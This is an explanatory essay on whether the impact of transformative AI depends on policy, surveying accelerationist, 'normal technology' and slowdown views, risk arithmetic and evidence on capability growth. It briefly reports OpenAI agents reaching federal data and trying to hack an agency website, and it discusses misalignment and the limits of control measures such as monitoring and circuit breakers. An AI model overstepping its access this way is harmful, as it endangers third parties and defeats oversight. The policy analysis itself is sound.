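# Does the Net Impact of Transformative AI Depend on Policy? Conditional Optimism and Pessimism

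## What it means for AI's impact to depend on policy

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Predictions of its effects range from extraordinary wealth to human extinction, and many are conditional. Conditional optimists expect a good outcome if governments or companies take certain actions, while conditional pessimists expect a bad one unless they do. Unconditional optimists and pessimists expect a good or a bad outcome under almost any policy.

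The distinction is older than the current argument about AI. In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer compared complacent optimism to the feeling of a child waiting for presents, and conditional optimism to that of a child planning a treehouse, who expects something very good if there are wood and nails and other children agree to help. Romer first made this comparison in 2016, when writing about natural resources and climate change, and restated it after the 2018 Nobel prize in economics.

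Romer was responding to a puzzle in a paper by Martin Stuermer and Gregor Schwerhoff. Over two centuries, the quantity of resources that people extract each year grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold, yet prices showed no long-run tendency to rise, so technological progress seemed effortless. Romer answers that progress does take effort, but the benefits are so much larger that the effort is easy to overlook. Economists call this kind of progress endogenous because it comes from choices made inside the economy. If progress is endogenous, policy matters more than it would if technology advanced on its own, because policy shapes inventors' incentives.

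Incentives can also encourage harmful innovation. The market price of fossil fuel leaves out the damage from greenhouse gases, so a cheaper way to extract oil makes the world worse off, and people will invent too many such methods unless the government corrects the price. Romer proposed a tax that starts very low and rises on a public schedule, so that innovators find ways to avoid it before it gets high. The general lesson that policy can correct the incentives for innovation applies to AI too, but the gradual schedule may not. It suits a harm that builds up over decades, and people who expect AI to improve very fast doubt that governments will have that long to act.

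Romer disliked using pessimism to rouse people because he thought it breeds denial and apathy. But a conditional pessimist may disagree with a conditional optimist only about what governments will do, and one person can be both. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, written up in Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, said that humanity would probably learn to make advanced AI share human values if it carried out his group's plan really well. All things considered, he thought humanity would not learn in time. These views are consistent because the first is conditional on the plan being carried out really well, while the second includes the chance that nobody adopts it or that those who do carry it out badly.

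### What the terms cover

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016) used it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Because readers kept underestimating how large a change this meant, Muehlhauser (2019) charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

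Economists have proposed numerical thresholds for transformative AI. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold at growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) of at least three to five times the historical average, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). An earlier draft of the agenda, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, cites a higher threshold proposed by others of 30% output growth a year, about ten times the average of the industrial age.

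Both tests define transformative AI by its effects. If AI counts as transformative only once it has transformed something, then a government that prevents the transformation has also, by definition, prevented transformative AI, and there is no transformative AI whose impact the policy could have changed. Karnofsky's longer definition partly avoids this problem by including a test of whether AI systems could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. The sensible reading is that technology sets what is possible and policy helps determine which possibility comes about. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives surveillance as an example. Well-funded governments can already conduct it on a huge scale, and whether this permanently changes the power of authoritarian states to suppress dissent depends more on politics than on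 technology.

Superintelligence is a narrower concept, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences while remaining poor at much else.

Net impact means the benefits minus the harms, and it depends on whom one counts. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a model by Athey and Morton in which workers in countries that import AI lose jobs, and their money buys less because AI providers with monopoly power take the surplus. In that model, AI can raise productivity and still lower welfare in the importing country. GDP growth would also be a poor measure of net impact because GDP misses free digital goods and many quality improvements. The draft agenda treats social welfare, including health,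 happiness and meaning, as the final objective.

The total also depends on the period measured. Muehlhauser writes that the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had arrived. If AI is similar, governments could lose most of their influence over the outcome well before anyone feels it.

A policy response is whatever governments do about AI, or companies do under rules or agreements, and doing nothing counts as a response. The International AI Safety Report warns policymakers that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm, according to a summary by the think tank IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. How a policy is carried out also matters, so two people discussing "the policy" may be picturing very different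 versions of it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a regime based on assessments of how risky each AI company is. The group judges that a good version would be ideal, because companies would gain by agreeing to use safer but less efficient methods. But risk assessment is subjective, so the regime would be less robust than simpler rules under an incompetent or malicious government.

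### Combining conditional risks

A short formula connects what a policy would achieve with the chance that it happens:

P(catastrophe) = P(policy) × P(catastrophe given policy) + P(no policy) × P(catastrophe given no policy)

Suppose two analysts agree that the risk of catastrophe is 10% with a certain policy and 50% without it. One gives the policy a 20% chance of adoption, and gets an overall risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%. The other gives it an 80% chance, and gets 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. The first estimate is more than twice the second, even though the analysts agree about how dangerous the technology is and how much the policy would help. They disagree only about how likely the policy is to be adopted.

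Agreement on the final figure can be just as misleading. With a 60% chance that the policy is adopted, the same two risks combine to 26%. Someone who thinks the risk is 26% whether or not the policy passes will report the same number but see no safety case for the policy.

For this reason, a "probability of doom" alone is of little use to a legislator. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader commenting on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, compared it to the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity. An estimate of that chance can ignore anything humans might do, or it can include their attempts to stop the asteroid, which makes it lower. With AI risk, it is often unclear which kind of estimate a figure is. Sharpe added that policymaking needs an estimate of what the intervention would cause, and that even a forecast that assumes a policy passes does not quite provide this, since a world where it passes may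 differ in other ways.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats catastrophe as a hazard, meaning the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of 1% a month gives a probability of about 11% over one year and about 70% over ten. A policy that makes AI development safer each month but stretches it over many more months could therefore raise or lower the total risk.

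Gan also uses two conditional risks proposed by the AI Futures Project. If development runs at full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe during that period is 75%. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. Gan uses these figures as scenario inputs, not as estimates. In the formula, a 20% chance of adopting the policy gives an overall risk of 68%, and an 80% chance gives 47%. Somebody who believed these numbers would think the policy well worth having and still find the future frightening. A large gap between the two conditional risks makes a policy important, but optimism requires the risk under the policy to be low.

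Regulation can even increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Romer was willing to bet that once the United States took the lead on climate, other countries would be easier to coordinate than most people think. But in Gan's model, a country that restrains its own AI companies while a rival keeps racing can make the world less safe. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe, but it raises global risk because it slows that country late in the process, when the rival can catch up with highly capable systems of its own. This result comes from one illustrative calibration, in which other domestic rules do better, but it shows that more regulation does not necessarily reduce risk.

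Some researchers doubt that this argument should use single probabilities. CSET's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from a policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that there is little data or detailed theory behind them, and recommends another way to express uncertainty. The objection is fair against anyone who treats 42% as a measurement, but weaker against using the formula to locate a disagreement, because that also works with rough ranges.

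### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about AI policy usually mix up how much a policy would change the risk, how likely governments are to adopt it, and how to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. The reception of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* illustrates this. The 2026 scenario describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to limit the pace of AI development, in a way each side can verify, and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the plan but does not predict it, and gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

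In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi collected ten common objections to the plan. Several are about adoption: America would never do it, China would never do it, or nothing so unlikely ever happens. Others are about the size of the gap. Some critics say the plan is unnecessary because markets will make AI safe anyway, while others say it would fail because the technical problem is too hard. Another objection is about weighing the plan's benefits against its harms, since controls on computing power impose real costs and invite authoritarian government.

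Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If China would never sign, the plan is unlikely to be adopted, but we can't infer from that how safe the world would be if China did sign. The chance of adoption does matter when deciding where to put effort. Suppose one policy would cut the risk by 40 percentage points and has a 5% chance of passing, while another would cut it by 5 points and has a 60% chance. Compared with a world where neither could pass, the first lowers the overall risk by 2 points and the second by 3. An advocate would also want to know how much campaigning could change either chance.

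Deciding whether to adopt a policy also requires an estimate of how good the non-catastrophic outcomes would be, which the formula leaves out. In the invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 10% with the policy and 50% without it. If a catastrophe is worth 0 and a good outcome without the policy is worth 100, going without the policy is worth 50 on average. With the policy, a good outcome happens 90% of the time, so the policy is worth adopting if that outcome is worth at least 56. It could destroy more than two-fifths of the benefits of AI and still be the better choice. If the risks were 10% and 12%, it could destroy only about 2% of them. People who disagree about whether a slowdown sacrifices too much therefore often do so because they estimate the risk differently.

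### From good by default to halt only

People who think AI is good by default believe the risk is low even without new policy. They see regulation as the main danger because it gives up benefits or adds hazards. Their optimism is nearly unconditional, since it depends only on governments holding back on regulation.

A more cautious group expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, leaving time for ordinary laws and institutions to adjust. They tend to doubt that superintelligence would be all-powerful. In a reaction to *AI 2040* that thezvi quotes, the writer Timothy B. Lee described an "epistemic chasm" between people who have this doubt and people who don't, with each side baffled by the other's intuition.

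Many economists think growth is likely but are unsure who will gain from it, because most of the gains may go to the owners of capital. In a model by Restrepo, which Agrawal and colleagues describe, the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) falls towards zero even though people still do some work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, reach the conditional conclusion that the transition has no predetermined path and could bring widely shared wealth or, "without thoughtful management", mass unemployment and worse.

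The AI Futures Project holds that the outcome depends on whether a slowdown is negotiated. It expects enormous benefits from AI, but also a high risk of losing everything before they arrive. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that anyone who wants the abundance has to avoid the risks.

Those at the far end of the range think only a halt would prevent catastrophe, because a slowdown would still leave the risk too high. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that Plan A probably would not work as written, since people and AI systems working together on the safety problem would likely settle on wrong answers. Soares is still a conditional pessimist, because he thinks that a shutdown "has a shot" and that attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to order one.

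## The view that AI is good by default and regulation is the main danger

The best-known statement of this view is Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He believes everything good depends on growth, so slowing technology down makes people worse off. He endorses accelerationism, meaning "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and expects AI to be a "universal problem solver". His list of enemies includes central planning, regulatory capture and the Precautionary Principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they can show that it is safe.

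By 2025 people with similar views were writing US policy. David Sacks, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, posted in 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" (CGTN, 2026). That November, Andreessen warned a Federal Reserve conference that regulation could limit AI's economic impact, according to *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026).

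### The record of past technology

Andreessen lists old problems and the inventions that solved them, such as the Green Revolution for starvation and vaccines for pandemics. People have warned for centuries that machines would ruin workers, but Andreessen says that in 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before. Such warnings have been wrong so often that an optimist can fairly ask why the latest one is more believable.

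The record of past technologies is impressive, but governments regulated many of them as they spread. Medicines, aircraft and cars raised welfare under testing requirements and safety standards, so their success doesn't show how they would have turned out without regulation. A long run of survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

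A larger difficulty is that earlier technologies, such as vaccines, were tools with no goals of their own. The main worry about superintelligence is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Andreessen answers that humans "will always be the masters of technology", but this only asserts what the sceptic doubts. A better answer starts from his claims elsewhere in the manifesto that change happens only at the margin and that people should test ideas empirically. If AI improves in small steps, people may find its faults while they are still easy to fix. That may be right, but then the optimism depends on how fast AI improves and whether people test it.

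### What delay costs

Andreessen writes that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that any slowdown will cause deaths. He calls the deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". The word is extreme, but the argument behind it is serious. People harmed by a bad product often know what harmed them and can complain, while people who die because a cure arrived two years late rarely learn that it could have come sooner. Officials therefore take the blame for harms they allow but almost never for benefits they prevent, so even well-meaning officials will tend to be too cautious.

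Andreessen's chief example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States did not build them. Andreessen blames the Precautionary Principle and considers this perhaps the most catastrophic Western mistake of the past half-century.

The public also bears most of the loss from delay. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture about 2% of the value they create and the other 98% goes to everyone else. If AI follows the same pattern, the public loses about 49 times as much from a delay as the developer does, so even strong objections from the industry would understate the total loss.

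This is the most persuasive part of the case, but it includes only the lives lost to delay. If moving faster raises the chance of a catastrophe, haste takes lives too, and those lives matter as much. Whether a delay loses more lives than it saves has to be calculated from how much it reduces the risk and how much the earlier benefits are worth.

Whether lighter regulation would bring AI's benefits sooner also depends on what is delaying them. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), the administration named slow adoption by large organisations as the bottleneck, not necessarily a shortage of models. It blamed complicated regulation, but also distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". It added that AI predictions are of little use to scientists who can't run more experiments, and proposed investing in automated laboratories. If this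 is right, lighter rules for the most powerful models might not speed up a particular cure, and a good safety standard could get AI into hospitals sooner.

### Whether companies will make AI safe anyway

Companies have a reason to please their customers even without regulation. Andreessen writes that when buyers stay away, a seller either learns from it or leaves the market, and he cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that the people close to the buyer have the useful knowledge. A business that buys an AI system wants it to do what its staff ask, so a developer whose models leak data or ignore instructions should lose sales. The developer also knows far more about the model than a government official does.

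The Trump administration relies on a version of this argument. In September 2026 it unveiled an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi 2026) reports that officials, including Scott Kupor, co-chair of the White House's new "super intelligence" task force, think outside audits and direct reports to company boards have consequences under securities law that rival traditional oversight.

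Securities law protects investors and the need to sell protects customers, but neither does much for third parties. Romer's point about oil applies here, since a product's price can leave out damage to people who neither buy nor sell it. In the same month as the accord, Robles's publication, Nextgov, reported that OpenAI agents had accessed Census and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI could have satisfied all its customers and still put those agencies at risk.

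Courts make companies pay for some damage to outsiders, as optimists can point out, but no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it is worth, and liability law is itself a policy. Competition may further weaken the incentive to prevent harm, because a developer that spends two extra months on testing could lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Rules that protect large companies

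Accelerationists also distrust regulation because it can favour large companies over startups. A $5 million licence would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue, but it could stop a startup from launching. Large companies can therefore profit even from rules they complain about. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policies the number one threat to startups. The danger grows if officials decide who may build AI, since the state and a few approved companies would then control it together. Kupor raised a different objection in an interview with Curi, arguing that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately.

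Events in 2026 gave some support to the worry about approved companies. In June Trump signed an order asking AI companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order covers only models above a threshold of cyber capability, and The Washington Times (2026) noted that it explicitly forbids interpreting it as a licensing requirement. By October, however, Conner (2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models it covered or who could see it. As early as June, some people in the industry, which had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, already wanted Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble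 to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

But a secret process is as much a reason for clearer rules as for fewer rules. A published rule with a high threshold would exempt startups and make private access to officials less valuable. Large companies also have advantages that don't come from regulation. In the Action Plan, the administration observed that large-scale computing power often requires long contracts that many startups can't afford. It proposed that the government help build a spot market for computing power, like those for commodities.

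### Falling behind a rival

Andreessen writes that technologically weak democracies lose to their autocratic rivals, leaving everyone worse off. The administration makes the same case on its website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, predicting that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. On this view, powerful AI would be built even if the United States held back, but China would build it first.

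Gan's result that one-sided restraint can raise global risk gives this argument some support, but it applies only when one country slows down alone. A limit that both countries accept and can check need not give either one the lead. And if the first country to build superintelligence can't control it, being first doesn't help that country. An accelerationist may answer that China would never keep such an agreement, but that prediction about how governments will behave doesn't show that AI is safe.

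### What the optimists want from governments

Anyone who thinks regulation is the main danger already believes that policy makes a large difference. Accelerationists would have no reason to campaign if nobody could steer technology. Parts of Andreessen's manifesto read as though progress were an automatic upward spiral that has run for centuries and never ends. But near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is "open, not predetermined", and his list of patron saints includes Romer, whose optimism depends on governments correcting bad incentives.

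They ask governments to do a lot. The Action Plan, which CSET attributes to Sacks, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, proposes lighter environmental review for data centres, federal land to build them on, measures to stop power stations from closing early, and public money for retraining and laboratories. Some of its proposals add regulation, including new export controls on components of chip-making equipment and possible tariffs to stop allies from selling what American companies are barred from selling. Another proposal would have the government contract only with developers whose language models are free from "top-down ideological bias". Sorelle Friedler, writing for Brookings, objected that this interferes with private companies' design decisions about speech.

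The longest fight has been over state laws, because companies do not want to comply with a patchwork of rules. In 2025 the administration sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but it failed in the Senate after advocates for states' rights and children's online safety objected, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. In the Action Plan, the administration then sought to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order on a national policy framework. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

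By then the White House was offering to accept federal laws on children's online safety, AI-made replicas of people and age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). An optimist who supports such a trade accepts some regulation to prevent more of it. A separate bipartisan draft in the House would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

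The administration itself has never been united. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that Trump signed the June order less than two weeks after postponing a similar one because he feared it would weaken America's technological edge. Curi found that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael remained wary of it.

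The Democrats won the November midterms, and *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026) told the law firm's clients to expect more congressional oversight. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs. Someone who believes that regulation is the main danger had reason to become more pessimistic about AI's impact that month, even if nothing about the technology had changed.

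The Action Plan includes more government action against harm to third parties than its language about red tape suggests. It would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. For powerful AI models, it proposes testing for national security risks in partnership with the developers. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, objected that even the June 2026 order lets companies release such models without meaningful evaluation, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Treating DNA more strictly than AI makes sense if checking models would cost far more, or if the danger from them is much less certain. The principle that markets will ensure safety is a weaker justification, because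 the administration did not trust markets to do that for DNA.

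## The view that AI will spread slowly and ordinary policy can manage it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA. They trust markets less than the accelerationists do, but they think governments can handle AI without extraordinary powers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect effects on that scale to take decades, which would give people and institutions time to adapt.

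Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "normal" to mean minor. Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also intend the view partly as advice. Steve Newman, whose *Lab vs. Life* they reviewed in draft, summarizes the view as a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it departs from the pattern of past technologies. The choice is to keep humans in the loop even when AI becomes good enough to tempt people to remove them. Because the good outcome requires that choice, Narayanan and Kapoor are conditional optimists.

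### From methods to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies build applications on them, such as code editors. Individuals and firms then adopt the applications. Over a longer period, organisations rearrange their work and legislators change laws to make full use of them. A new method changes the economy only after all these stages, and each has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

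Invention is slow where AI has to learn from the real world. The game-playing system AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, because developers have to collect data on real roads and can only try harder conditions once the cars can handle easier ones. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan claims that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Much of what it would need to know is a trade secret or an unwritten habit within an organisation.

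Building an application takes longer than one might expect from a benchmark score, because a product has to be reliable as well as capable. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is different from answering exam questions. Tasks that are easier to score automatically tend to be less like professional work.

Safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a hospital software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Even in safer settings, people need time to learn how to use AI. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that giving people access to AI is different from changing what they do. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason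 at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

Reorganisation is the slowest stage. Factories that swapped a steam engine for a large electric motor gained little until they rebuilt the floor around small motors on each machine. Some institutions barely change. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. In competitive fields such as law, faster work may just mean that both sides produce more of it. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, includes one from February 2026 on why AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper.

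### Why people would stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is incoherent. They believe few important tasks reward enormous amounts of calculation the way chess does. Election results, for example, depend partly on chance, so trained forecasters with simple tools may already predict them nearly as well as possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people with such tools at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

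Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. Modern humans have nearly the same genes as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and institutions. A very capable AI system could likewise remain weak if people limit what it can reach. Even without solving misalignment, operators can test the system before use, monitor it, give it only the access its job requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it exceeds set limits. Like the accelerationists, Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want reliable AI for commercial reasons. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks and supervising AI.

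Newman points out that AI could strain this arrangement without superhuman insight. Millions of copies working at the level of a talented person, but much faster, could outpace their supervisors, and competition could reward firms for checking less. The AI Futures Project argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that control without alignment is not enough. Companies also don't reliably keep access narrow. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents got into federal data. Such incidents strengthen the case for the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but they are evidence against the prediction that companies will adopt those controls unprompted.

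### Resilience and nonproliferation

Slow adoption does not protect against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Their answer to misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on what governments do to help the defenders.

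One approach is nonproliferation, which means limiting powerful AI to a few actors. Helen Toner gives the usual argument for it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The premises are that advanced AI could make it much easier to release a new pathogen or hack critical infrastructure, that enough people would want to try, that society can't reliably stop them, and that one success could kill millions. The conclusion is that governments must prevent wide access. Toner thinks the premises are basically right but rejects the conclusion.

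Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation for AI because they think it can't work for long. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and preventing their spread has still taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. The core techniques of AI are widely known, and when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind the best closed models. To keep AI from spreading, a government would have to impose more and more restrictions. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, those restrictions would fail all at once, in a society that had not prepared for it.

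They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example is software security. Programs that find bugs automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use these programs, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the same programs to find and fix bugs. In the early years, though, teenagers brought down major websites.

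The policies they favour include:

- AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and rewards for people who report flaws in their systems
- screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and experts who try to get around both
- transparency and audit requirements for AI companies, with legal protection for outside safety researchers
- early-warning systems and research on the harms that AI causes in use
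- a free press and fair labour markets, which they consider a defence against catastrophe as well as good in themselves
- AI literacy, worker training, open data and energy supply, which help useful AI to spread

Proponents of this view think governments would do harm by licensing AI development, restricting open-weight models or requiring approval for each release, because such rules burden companies that have not caused the harm the rules target, cut off beneficial uses and concentrate power. They object less to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare, and they consider export controls on chips a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree.

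Resilience is more convincing for software than for biology. A company can patch a program within days of an attack, but vaccinating the public against a new virus takes much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make all of these harder to obtain now. Such measures lower the chance of an attack, but the ability to recover offers little protection if a single failure can kill millions. Delaying access to the AI by a few months might then be very valuable, provided defenders use the time to prepare.

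Their own account of American government is also discouraging. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, but they describe the federal government as sclerotic. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and protection for researchers, which people with opposite views of AI agree on. Ordinary policy is therefore a demanding condition, because even without emergency powers it requires a government that does routine work well.

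### How fast AI is improving

The nonprofit METR gives AI models tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

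METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

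AI companies already depend on these abilities. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at the company in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Most of this evidence comes from work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to train models by trial and error. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which needs judgement, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving on tasks that are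 hard to score, but from a lower level.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures from AI companies' own internal work. The comparison used time horizons, meaning the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about 18 months of progress, which would matter little if AI were improving at the same rate on messy, real work. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October, which suggests that AI may be improving more slowly on such work.

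### How fast people are adopting it

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

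The effect on the economy is smaller still. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3% so far, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI and from shareholders feeling richer. Furman calls the signs that AI has made work more productive "debatable and not large".

AI can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, because the two depend on different things. A developer can improve one model and offer it to everyone the same day. Each hospital that wants to use it must then check that it works for its own patients, connect it to its records, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff. A much better model may shorten some of this work, but it would do little to speed up regulators' decisions.

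Narayanan and Kapoor expected this combination. They warned in 2025 that people should not become more sympathetic to their view when a model disappoints, or more sceptical of it after a breakthrough. The adoption figures fit their account well, but they also fit the account of people who expect an explosion of AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the reply of those who expect rapid diffusion, which is that electricity took decades to raise measured productivity and that far more capable AI might solve its own deployment problems by learning on the job. An explosion of AI research could also happen inside a few companies without hospitals adopting anything, so slow adoption in 2026 is weak evidence against it.

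### If AI research itself is automated

An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. METR looked for early signs of one at Anthropic and estimated that the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and suggests that AI research could be fully automated in less than a year.

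Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks to appear. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes half the work a hundred times faster, the whole goes only about twice as fast. The same speed-up applied to 90% of the work makes the whole about nine times as fast, and applied to 99%, about fifty times. Anthropic's own figures seem to fit this pattern, with 45 times as much code per engineer but only about twice the pace of progress, although the figures cover different periods and the amount of code is a crude measure of output. But a moderate speed-up of all the work, which could keep growing, would also double the pace, so we can't tell from the measured pace which has happened.

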